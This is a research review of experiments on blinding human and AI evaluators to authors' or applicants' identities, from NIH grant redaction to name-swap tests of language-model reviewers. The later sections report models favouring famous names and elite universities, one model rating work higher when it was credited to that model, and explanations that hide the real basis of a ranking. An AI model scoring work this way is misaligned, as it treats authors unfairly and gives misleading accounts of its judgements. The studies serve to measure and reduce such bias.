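Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job and had technology workers assess the applications. Some assessors saw names and some didn't, and some also saw a score from an AI recruitment tool. Women scored substantially lower than men when names were visible and about the same when names were hidden. Showing assessors the AI scores also closed the gap, even with names visible. However, the study masked names only for the human assessors and didn't change the AI tool's input.

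In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants to different interview formats and studied AI assessment of the answers, but they compared the formats with one another. A trial registered as *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions* removes gender from an algorithm's inputs, but the algorithm suggests wages to employers advertising jobs and doesn't evaluate writing.

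A field study could also measure whether masking changes who applies, which can't be learned from rescoring old applications. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) found, in an online experiment with a simulated job market, that hiding gender and age made people who didn't fit the stereotype for a coding job more likely to apply. If the new applicants had weaker records than those who would have applied anyway, the average gap between groups could widen even though more people from the new applicants' group got jobs. An employer could separate masking's effect on who applies from its effect on scores by promising masked scoring in a random half of its job advertisements, then scoring every application with and without masking.

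## What trials of blinding human reviewers found

Scientific funders, journals and conferences have shown some reviewers a submission with its authors' names and other reviewers a version without them, then compared the scores. AI evaluators still lack a field comparison of this kind.

### Redacting grant applications at the NIH

Between 2000 and 2006, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 29.3% of new applications for its main research grant from White scientists and 17.1% of those from Black scientists, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (Taffe and Gilpin, 2021). The agency then tested whether hiding applicants' identities from reviewers would narrow the gap.

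*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 applications that the NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists led 400 of them. Another 400, led by White scientists, matched the first set on original score, career stage, broad field and several other features. The last 400 were a random sample of White scientists' applications.

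A team of 25 people removed names, institutions and other clues to applicants' identities from the applications. Six new reviewers then scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), three reading the original and three the redacted version. This produced 7,155 reviews.

| Applicants | Average score with identity visible | Average score when redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
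| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

The gap in scores between Black applicants and matched White applicants fell by about half, from a Cohen's d of 0.20 to 0.10 (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation). It narrowed because White applicants' scores got worse, while Black applicants' scores hardly changed.

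Nakamura and colleagues' preregistered main analysis tested whether redaction affected the two groups differently, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.29-point narrowing of the gap between the groups to a 0.05-point widening. The experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2, about twice the difference it found, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

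A secondary analysis, which used the random sample of White applicants, did find a significant difference. Nakamura and colleagues argue that the similar pattern in both analyses matters more than which one reached significance. That is reasonable, but the researchers hadn't registered the secondary analysis, and it isn't an independent confirmation because both analyses use the same 400 applications from Black scientists.

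Redacting each application took two to eight hours, and checking it took another two to four. The NIH receives about 55,000 applications a year (Taffe, 2021, *Blinding peer review*). Redacting and checking them all would take between 220,000 and 660,000 hours, or roughly 120 to 370 people working full-time for a year.

Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews of redacted applications. Excluding reviews that identified the applicant made little difference to the results. Redaction did hide race from many reviewers, who recognised Black applicants as Black in 58% of reviews of the original applications and 28% of reviews of the redacted ones. Reviewers of redacted applications guessed race correctly 70% of the time, little better than the 67% they would have scored by always answering "White", since two thirds of the applicants were White.

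### Lost reputation or lost context

The drop in White applicants' scores probably had little to do with reviewers no longer knowing their race. Reviewers still guessed that White applicants were White 87% of the time, compared with 93% before redaction. Nakamura and colleagues suggest two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that redaction removed a halo effect, which is the tendency to rate everything about a person more highly because of a good general impression. A reviewer who sees a famous name or university may assume that a vague plan will work out. White applicants would lose more from redaction if more of them were well known or worked at well-known universities.

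The other explanation is that redaction damaged the applications. A scientist known for a technique might leave out the details, expecting reviewers to see the name and know that the team can do it. Without the name, the plan looks incomplete. In the French trial of anonymous résumés, lost context seems to have hurt minority applicants, but here it would mostly hurt established scientists, who are disproportionately White.

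If lost context explains the narrower gap, the White applicants' advantage would return once applicants knew that reviewers wouldn't see their names and wrote the missing details into the text. The existing data can't show whether lost context is the cause. The random sample of White applicants included fewer early-career scientists than the matched sample and lost more points, but either explanation would account for that.

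In a better test, all applicants would write for blind review, and a random half of the reviewers would then see the applicants' names. Every application would make sense without a name, so any advantage from showing names would have to come from the names themselves or from what reviewers know about the applicants.

If redaction damaged every application equally, making each score 0.16 points worse, then something else, such as the removal of a penalty, must have improved Black applicants' scores by 0.12 points. The experiment measured only the net change, so an effect near zero doesn't show that Black applicants faced no bias.

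Some of the lost advantage may also have been fair. The NIH tells reviewers to assess the investigators and their research environment, so redaction removed some information that reviewers were supposed to use. Taffe adds that the experiment left out the panel meetings where NIH reviewers discuss the better applications and vote on final scores. The experiment therefore can't show how blinding would affect the whole process.

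### Famous authors and prestigious institutions

The evidence that blinding has an effect is strongest for prestige. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups and let only one group see who had written the papers. Almost all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group.

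Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the blind reviewers' scores, then calculated how much prestige changed the odds that a sighted reviewer would recommend a paper of a given quality. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58 and an author from a top technology company by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive recommendation, a famous author or top university would raise that to about 35%, and a top company to about 41%.

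These figures may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) point out in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the method can detect bias where none exists. Two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was 0.38), so their average score was only a rough measure of quality. If papers from top universities really were better, the model would attribute only about half of that difference to quality and the rest to the university, even if the university had not influenced any reviewer.

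In simulations without any bias, the test could report bias at least half the time, when it was supposed to do so at most 5% of the time. Sighted reviewers had also seen the authors' names when choosing which papers they wanted to review, so they may have been keener on the papers they received. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the conference was free of bias.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided having to estimate quality by giving all reviewers the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Both also co-wrote *Nobel and novice*. A finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither.

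The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations didn't include an author's name, because the name couldn't have influenced their decision to take part.

| Author shown on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave a more favourable overall verdict and higher ratings for the paper's organisation and its figures and tables, which were identical in every version.

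Blinding would help a novice less than the table suggests. In a normal single-blind process, the invitation would show the author's name, and Huber and colleagues found that people who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were relatively lenient. This offset part of his disadvantage, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage was still large. The experiment also involved only one paper, and Smith is an extremely famous economist, so an ordinary professor's name probably has a much smaller effect.

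Tomkins and colleagues describe a similar 2016 experiment in which Okike and colleagues sent a fabricated paper to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. The paper listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors. Of the 119 people who reviewed it, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable.

Prestige doesn't always help authors, however. In a trial by Rebecca Blank published in 1991, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Blinding didn't significantly change acceptance rates for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but authors at mid-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

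### Authors' countries

The best evidence about authors' countries comes from a trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, described in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023). The trial covered all of the roughly 3,700 papers submitted over three years, and editors sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. Every author had to submit an anonymised manuscript, and the journal then added a title page with the authors' details to a random half of the manuscripts.

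Papers from richer countries received better scores and were more likely to be invited to revise when reviewers could see the authors. Papers from poorer countries did about equally well either way. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023), the trial's main paper, reports that the two groups had similar outcomes when the authors were hidden. A comparison of countries with high and low English proficiency showed much the same pattern.

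As at the NIH, blinding narrowed the gap by lowering the scores of the higher-scoring group. But lost context can't explain the drop at *Functional Ecology*, because both sets of reviewers read manuscripts that the authors had prepared for blind review. This makes a reputation effect more plausible at the NIH too, but it doesn't settle the question, because grant reviewers have to judge whether a team can carry out a plan, while reviewers of a finished paper can see what the team did.

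Other experiments have found less bias by country. In one, included in the systematic review *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, people rated the strength of the evidence in research abstracts 1.35 points higher out of 100 when the abstracts were attributed to a richer country rather than a poorer one, a difference that could be due to chance. Another study of abstracts reached the conclusion in its title, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* (2021). However, *The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites a comparison at a medical conference in which single-blind reviewers favoured abstracts from prestigious institutions in English-speaking countries.

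Optional blinding is unlikely to achieve the same result as the *Functional Ecology* trial. Fox notes that authors from richer countries, who gain most from showing their names, are the least likely to hide them. The effects of optional blinding are also hard to measure. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* (2024) reports higher rejection rates for double-blind submissions than for single-blind ones, but it covers only 1,515 double-blind submissions, compared with 26,856 single-blind. The papers were also not randomly assigned, so blinding may have removed an advantage, or the double-blind papers may have been weaker to begin with.

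### Gender

Trials of blinding have found much less consistent effects for gender. At *Functional Ecology*, blinding made no difference to the gap between men and women, and women's papers did as well as men's or slightly better. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that having a female author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 0.78 when reviewers saw the names, but this could have been chance. Blank's trial also found a small disadvantage for women that wasn't statistically significant.

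Tomkins and colleagues then combined their result with earlier ones and found a significant bias against women overall. In one of the earlier studies, people rated conference abstracts under randomly assigned names and judged those with men's names to have more scientific merit. But some of the others only compared the same journal or conference before and after it introduced blinding, so they couldn't separate the effect of blinding from other changes.

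Such comparisons can be misleading. After the journal *Behavioral Ecology* switched to double-blind review in 2001, its share of papers with a female first author rose, and one team of researchers credited the new policy. Another team replied that the share had also risen at similar journals that hadn't switched. Cox and Montgomerie (2019), in *The cases for and against double-blind reviews*, later looked at papers published from 2010 to 2018 and found no more female authorships in *Behavioral Ecology* than in its single-blind counterparts.

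Blinding may still reduce gender bias in fields where that bias is stronger, but these trials don't support expecting a large effect everywhere.

### Whether blind reviewers choose worse papers

Two recent studies of conferences suggest that knowing an author's record does little to help reviewers recognise good work, though this help is a common argument for showing names.

CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a trial that followed conference submissions for five years. Blind scores predicted citations and publication as well as non-blind scores did. Predicting citations is a demanding test of blind review, because seeing the names should have helped reviewers if well-known authors attract citations for reasons unrelated to a paper's quality.

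In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Tim Pleskac and colleagues had reviewers assess every submission to another conference both with and without names. They report that the two kinds of rating predicted eventual publication and the quality of poster presentations similarly well. They call double-blind review "not a cure-all", but conclude that showing reviewers the names doesn't improve accuracy enough to justify the risk of favouritism.

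Blinded and unblinded reviewers agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, according to the working-paper version of *Blinded versus unblinded review*. Much of this disagreement may be unrelated to names. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference where two committees reviewed some of the same papers. The results implied that if the process were repeated, only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again.

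Blinding doesn't seem to discourage people from reviewing. At *Functional Ecology*, people were more likely to agree to review an anonymous paper, which shortened the average time to a decision by about 3.5 days. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that when the Finnish Medical Journal switched to double-blind review, the share of invitations that led to a review barely changed, from 67% to 66%. The Finnish study was a comparison over time rather than a randomised trial.

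There is less evidence about the reviews themselves. Tomkins and colleagues found that reviews averaged 2,073 characters from sighted reviewers and 2,061 from blind reviewers, but length is a weak measure of a review's usefulness. At the NIH, about 28% of the reviewers of redacted applications disagreed that reviewers could assess anonymised applications fairly, thoroughly and competently.

### How often reviewers recognise the authors

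*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author if they thought they could identify one.

| Conference | Reviews | Reviews with a guess | Guesses that named an author correctly | Papers with at least one correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 1,029 | 14% | 72% | 25% |
| OOPSLA | 636 | 30% | 85% | 50% |
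| PLDI | 1,154 | 26% | 74% | 44% |

Most reviewers didn't guess who had written the paper, and 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. But every paper had at least three reviewers, so the chance that at least one of them recognised an author was much higher than the chance that any single reviewer did. Some reviewers may also have had suspicions they didn't report.

Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often, but weren't significantly more accurate than those who called themselves knowledgeable. At ASE, the most common clue was the topic. Other clues were references to earlier work, data or code, and having reviewed a previous draft. Better anonymisation could hide some of these clues, but not a paper's topic.

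At PLDI, papers were much more likely to be accepted if reviewers had guessed who wrote them, whether or not the guesses were right. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for papers with a correct guess, 25.0% for papers for which every guess was wrong, and 6.8% for papers with no guess. Recognising the authors therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to guess when they liked a paper, because they associated good work with researchers they knew.

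Reviewers recognised authors more often at *Functional Ecology*. About 60% of reviewers of anonymous papers said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. So more than half of these reviewers had at least partly identified the authors, often from the research location or the species studied. Blinding still changed the outcomes. A suspicion may influence a reviewer less than a name on the title page, or most of the effect may come from reviewers who didn't recognise anyone. In the second case, perfect blinding would have had a larger effect than the trial measured.

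Reviewers can now also ask a language model who wrote a paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of its author and four other researchers in the field. The best model put the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers.

The comparison with people makes the model look better than it was, because the graduate researchers did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Something about the task may have misled them. The model also did poorly when Gloire and Mitra used a different database to find candidates with more similar research. Its shortlists then averaged 2.78 names and included the true author about 51% of the time, compared with 56% for random shortlists of that length. The models were old by 2026, though, and newer ones may do better.

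### Preprints and online searches

Many authors post preprints of their papers online before peer review, so a reviewer can find their names by searching for the title. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021. At ICML, a large machine learning conference, 36% of respondents admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. At EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation, 42% did. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and those who had searched may have been less willing to respond.

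Coming across a preprint by chance was rarer. ICML reviewers assigned a paper with a preprint had already seen it outside the review process 8.4% of the time. About 36% of submissions had preprints, so accidental exposure affected roughly 3% of reviews. EC reviewers had already seen papers with preprints 20.5% of the time, probably because their research community is smaller.

Preprints also reveal some authors more than others. At ICML, reviewers had already seen 10.9% of the preprints they were asked about from institutions in the top ten ranks, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Authors from higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post their papers early. Reviewers therefore seem slightly more likely to recognize the authors who benefit most from being recognized. Rastogi and colleagues didn't measure whether seeing a preprint changed a reviewer's score.

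A conference could ban preprints during review, but this would delay the spread of new results. Rastogi and colleagues suggest asking authors to submit under a different title with a reworded abstract, and setting clear rules against reviewers searching for their assigned papers. The American Economic Association instead announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review, partly because anonymity had become so hard to maintain.

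### Word choice in Gates Foundation proposals

Even when reviewers don't know who wrote a proposal, they may prefer a style that is more common in one group. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) studied research proposals to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers don't see applicants' names. The data covered 6,794 applications from US-based researchers between 2008 and 2017, according to the World Bank's *Gender bias and getting grants*.

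Women received significantly lower scores than men, and neither their topics nor measures of their previous work explained the gap. Word choice appeared to account for much of it. FHI 360's *Do I write like a girl?* explains that proposals with more "narrow" words, which belong to particular topics, tended to score lower, while those with more "broad" words scored higher. Women used more narrow words.

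The text features that predicted high scores, including the use of broad words, did not predict more innovative work later. Among successful applicants, women's scientific output increased more after the award than men's did, as one would expect if women had needed a stronger proposal to get the same score. In the sum G = N + P + Q, word choice therefore looks more like P (irrelevant proxies) than Q (quality).

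No reviewers saw the names, so the study did not test the effect of blinding. Blinding might have prevented an even larger gap, or it might have made no difference. The study also doesn't prove that the words themselves lowered the scores, since their use could be correlated with some other feature of the proposals that did.

### Research topics at the NIH

Black scientists who apply to the NIH tend to study different topics from other applicants. In 2019, Hoppe and colleagues found that these differences accounted for more than 20% of the racial gap in funding, and wondered whether reviewers were biased against the topics. According to *Steps towards equity in research*, they also found disparities in which applications reviewers chose to discuss and how they scored them.

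In *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (2021), Lauer, who had also worked on the 2019 study, re-examined the data with Doyle and other colleagues. They looked at 96,697 first-time applications and identified the 15 topics, out of 148, that accounted for half of the applications from Black scientists.

| | The 15 topics | All other topics |
|---|---|---|
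| Applications that reviewers discussed | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Median score of those discussed (10 is best, 90 is worst) | 40 | 39 |
| Applications funded | 8.2% | 8.8% |

Reviewers treated the two sets of topics about equally, but the NIH funded fewer applications on the 15 topics. Lauer and colleagues attribute this to how the agency divides its money. Its 24 grant-making institutes and centres each decide which applications to fund, and some can fund a much larger share than others. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of the applications it received, and Black scientists led less than 1% of the applications it received. The National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities received almost 15% of its applications from Black scientists and funded only 6.2% of all those it received.

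Once Lauer and colleagues accounted for these institutes' funding rates, an application's topic no longer predicted whether it would receive a grant. But Black applicants were still less likely to be funded. The adjustment reduced the statistical effect of race by only 14%, so most of the racial gap must have other causes.

The reanalysis makes reviewer bias against these topics a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the outcome is fair. The amount of money available for research on minority health is a choice that blinding reviewers can't change. An application with the same score is still less likely to be funded at an institute that funds 6% of its applications than at one that funds 15%.

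## Blinding AI reviewers of research compared with blinding people

Most economics journals tell reviewers who wrote a paper. In 2026, leading ones also began using Refine.ink, an AI tool, to check manuscripts before publication, as Popov (2026) notes in *Same Text, Different Filename*. If the text given to such a tool includes the title page, a famous name could bias the tool as it biases people. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the same text under different names.

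### Famous economists and elite universities

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, took 330 recent papers from 110 economics journals and made 27 versions of each. Twenty named an author, either a top-ranked economist or an invented person, six named a university, and one named neither. Four models, all now old, rated each version once as a submission to a top journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table shows how much some of these names changed the average rating compared with the version with no names.

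| Label on the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Top female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

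A famous man's name raised GPT-4o mini's score for a paper by more than coming from a top-25 journal rather than one ranked 51st to 75th did (0.30 points). Llama's smaller increase may partly reflect how little room its scores had to rise. In another part of the study, it gave anonymised papers an average of 5.72 out of 6, while GPT-4o mini gave them 3.69.

Three of the models rated top women 0.05 to 0.10 points below top men, which the researchers describe as a penalty for women. But the invented women did about as well as the invented men, so the gap may arise because the five top women are less famous than the five top men.

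GPT-4o mini also rated papers slightly higher with an invented author's name than with no name. It may slightly favour any named author, or its single rating of each anonymous version may have been low by chance. Comparing only the named versions avoids this problem, and papers still scored 0.31 points higher with a famous man's name than with an invented man's.

### Universities on machine learning papers

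*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. Each model reviewed every paper under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. All nine favoured the highly ranked universities, though by very different amounts. Among accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the highly ranked university the better score in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. The remaining comparisons for both models were ties.

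To find differences hidden by tied scores, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared soft ratings, which average the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 7, its visible score is 6 but its soft rating is 6.4. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. The researchers call this a hidden bias. The percentages show which university the model tends to favour but not by how much, because even a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win.

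They also checked how often adding a university changed the decision a model had made without author information. With QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, a highly ranked university turned 21.4% of rejections into acceptances, and a lower-ranked one turned 17.5%. A lower-ranked university turned 7.9% of acceptances into rejections, and a highly ranked one turned 3.2%. The choice of university therefore changed these rates by only four or five percentage points. Most of the papers that went from rejection to acceptance would have done so with either kind of university, perhaps because the model favours any named author or because its decisions are unstable.

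An author's publication record had a larger effect. The models scored an author whose profile listed 100 publications at top venues above one with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and rarely did the reverse. Gender effects were smaller and varied in direction. In some reviews, the models openly used the affiliation as evidence, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (Carnegie Mellon University).

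A later experiment found that author affiliation had almost no effect on scores. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two open-weight models 165 papers from ICLR 2026 with no author, a prestigious affiliation or an obscure one. In that order, the average scores out of 10 were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from Pixtral-Large.

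These models probably look fair because they barely distinguished between papers. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8, whereas the models, given only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. With an ordinary prompt, they also missed 88% of the errors Alharbi had planted. Scores this similar can't show much favouritism, but they are also no use for choosing papers. The obscure institutions were also invented, so they had no reputation that could lower their papers' scores.

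### A name in the filename

Popov tested much newer models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) in October 2026. He used four documents of his own that had never been online and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated the quality of the writing on a scale of 0 to 10, and did so 152 times for each combination of document and filename.

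His figures imply that adding his own first name, Sergey, raised the average mark by 0.12 points in GPT, 0.25 in Claude and 0.09 in Gemini, compared with the unlabelled file. "Chen" raised it by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.03. Partial masking could therefore be worse than none, because authors whose names were missed may gain a small advantage over those whose names were removed.

The difference between the scores for "Chen" and "Sergey" averaged at most about 0.05 points but varied widely between documents. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points less on an extract from a popular book. Four documents are too few to tell what triggers the reversal, but adding 0.05 points to every "Chen" score would not correct the scores.

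The effect of a label can also depend on how the text reaches the model, even when the model is the same. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed it from uploaded files. In that setup, Claude gave the exam answer 3.56 with no label and 4.25 when the filename credited Claude. When he ran the same comparison through a different interface, the marks were 5.57 and 5.58.

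### The same statement from different countries

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, stated nationality outright, whereas a name only hints at it. They had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and health topics, then rate how much they agreed with each one. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including no source, "a person", "a person from China" and the name of a language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

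When the statements had no named source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most in DeepSeek's Chinese reasoning model, by 6.2 percentage points. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which could have been chance.

The models seem to have judged whether the statement matched the view expected of someone from the source's country. Germani and Spitale argue that hostility to Chinese people isn't the cause. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare dropped from 95% to 0% when the source was "a person from the USA".

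Most research papers don't take a national position, so the effect on them is probably much smaller. A political scientist in Beijing who writes about Taiwan has more reason to worry, and hiding the affiliation would remove the mismatch.

### When the model already knows the work

Masking can't remove what a model learned in training. If the training text included a paper, it may also have included the authors' names, the journal and other people's opinions of the paper. A human reviewer can recognise a paper too, but usually only one from their own field.

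Researchers try to avoid this problem by testing models on papers newer than their training data. Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose articles that journals had published in late 2024 or early 2025. But as they point out, most economics papers circulate as preprints long before publication, so the models may have read earlier versions. If so, the anonymized papers weren't entirely anonymous, and the experiment may have underestimated the effect of a name. Popov's documents avoid this problem because they were unpublished.

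A model may also have prior knowledge of a text's subject. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Claude measurements of 100 genes and asked it to rank the 20 best targets for cancer drugs using only those data. One version used the genes' real names, and the other used codes such as Gene_088. In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked fifth under its code and first under its name. Claude's explanation for the higher rank cited KRAS's "proven therapeutic tractability", which was not in the data.

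Across four types of cancer, an average of 16% of the top 20 changed when the names were visible. When Cuccarese asked for the 20 best-value shares among about 500 large US companies, the change was larger, averaging seven of the 20 over five runs.

Some of these changes may be random. Each cancer comparison ran only once, and Cuccarese doesn't report how much two rankings would differ if both used codes. In the share test, though, some companies rose in four of the five runs when their names were visible, which suggests that chance wasn't the only cause. All the experiments used Claude, so other models may behave differently.

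The results also don't show that the coded rankings were better or worse, because both versions included all 11 drug targets that regulators had already approved. Cuccarese makes no claim about accuracy and accepts that outside knowledge can help, since drugs that act on KRAS do exist. The comparison measures only how much that knowledge affects the ranking.

Replacing a name with a code can also fail to hide the subject. A mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, whatever its label. Similarly, a research paper can be traced to its source if it builds on a dataset or method that only one laboratory uses.

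### Guessing the author of a new paper

A model can find clues to a paper's author even if it has never seen the paper before. Gloire and Mitra had models pick the author from five candidates, and the models seem to have relied mostly on topic. Shortlists of about two names included the author 84% of the time when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, compared with 62% when they worked on similar topics.

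Fame made little difference to how often the models guessed correctly. Their shortlists of about two names included a paper's most senior author 54% of the time and its most junior author 52%, compared with about 40% for random shortlists. But the models were told to guess and given a list of candidates. An AI reviewer has neither the instruction nor the list, and the experiment didn't test whether such guesses affect a review.

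### How AAAI-26 handled author identity

AAAI-26's AI reviewer received only the anonymous PDF of each paper, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). Authors had to anonymize their papers, as they would for human reviewers, so the AI reviews required no extra masking.

The reviewer ran on GPT-5, whose training data ended in September 2024, about a year before the conference reviewed the papers, so the training data probably included few of them. Web search was a bigger risk, because a search for related work can turn up the paper's preprint with the authors' names on it. Biswas and colleagues told the model to use only published work and disregard preprints. This instruction didn't technically block access to preprints, and they don't report how often the search returned a preprint of the paper under review.

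Afterwards, a second model checked the reviews for authors' names and for judgements that might reflect gender or geography, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. These checks found several papers that had broken the anonymity rules, for example through acknowledgements or links to public websites. But the second model was given only the reviews, so it could detect a breach only if the review showed signs of it. AAAI also relied on senior committee members to notice biased statements. But bias may not be visible in a review, just as it wasn't visible in Claude's explanations of its hiring decisions.

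A name-swap test, in which the AI reviews each paper under both a famous and an unknown name, would have been a better check on what happens when masking fails. Each review cost less than a dollar, so testing 1,000 papers this way would have cost less than $2,000. The official reviews had no scores, but the organisers could have asked for scores in the test.

### Where people and models differ

| | People | Language models |
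|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before reading | Their own field and the researchers in it | Anything in the training text, possibly including the paper |
| Searching for the author | Anyone can, and many admit to it | Only with a search tool, which the organiser can restrict or remove |
| Judging again without the name | Needs a different person | The same model can do it in a new conversation, but keeps what it learned in training |
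| Cost of masking | Low if authors do it, hours per application if staff do | The same, though software can do more of the work and testing is cheap |
| Consistency | Two reviewers often disagree | Repeated scores are usually close |
| Clues left after masking | Topic, style and references | The same clues |

Models are easier to study than people because they can judge the same text twice without remembering the first reading. The NIH needed six reviewers for every application because nobody could judge the same application both with and without a name. Popov collected 10,944 marks for about $36, or a third of a cent each, although his documents were much shorter than a research paper.

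Models are also more consistent than people. In Popov's test, 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's marks fell within about 0.3 points of its average for the same document and filename. But a consistent reviewer repeats its biases too. A professor who favours famous universities affects only the few papers they review, and the other reviewers may disagree, whereas a bias in the AAAI-26 system could affect all 22,977 papers it reviewed.

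### Which human findings carry over

Trials with people have mostly measured the effect of prestige, while most tests of models have measured the effects of gender and race, usually in hiring. A small name effect in a résumé test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a Nobel laureate's paper. The experiments with economics and machine learning papers are closer to the human trials, and they suggest that many models share the human preference for prestige.

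Blinding also seems to change scores in similar ways for human and AI reviewers. As at *Functional Ecology*, it would mainly lower the scores of favoured authors. Hiding names from GPT-4o mini would lower famous economists' scores by about 0.4 points and leave unknown authors' scores roughly unchanged. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, authors from Chulalongkorn would gain 0.15 points. Gender effects are small and inconsistent in both people and models.

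The size of the effects found in human reviewers does not carry over to AI reviewers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing the effect of Vernon Smith's name with their own results, because his paper was still unpublished and the papers they used had already been accepted by journals. The rates at which human reviewers recognise authors don't carry over either, because they depend on professional contacts and browsing habits that a model doesn't have.

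It's also unclear whether names help models judge papers more accurately. In two conference studies, human reviewers predicted a paper's later success about as well without names as with them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to anonymised papers from better journals, so models can judge papers to some extent without names. But they didn't test whether adding the real authors' names would improve those judgements.

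A direct comparison would give people and models the same new papers under the same names. The paper by Smith and Inoua would be a poor choice, because a current model may well have been trained on accounts of the experiment and be able to identify who wrote the paper.
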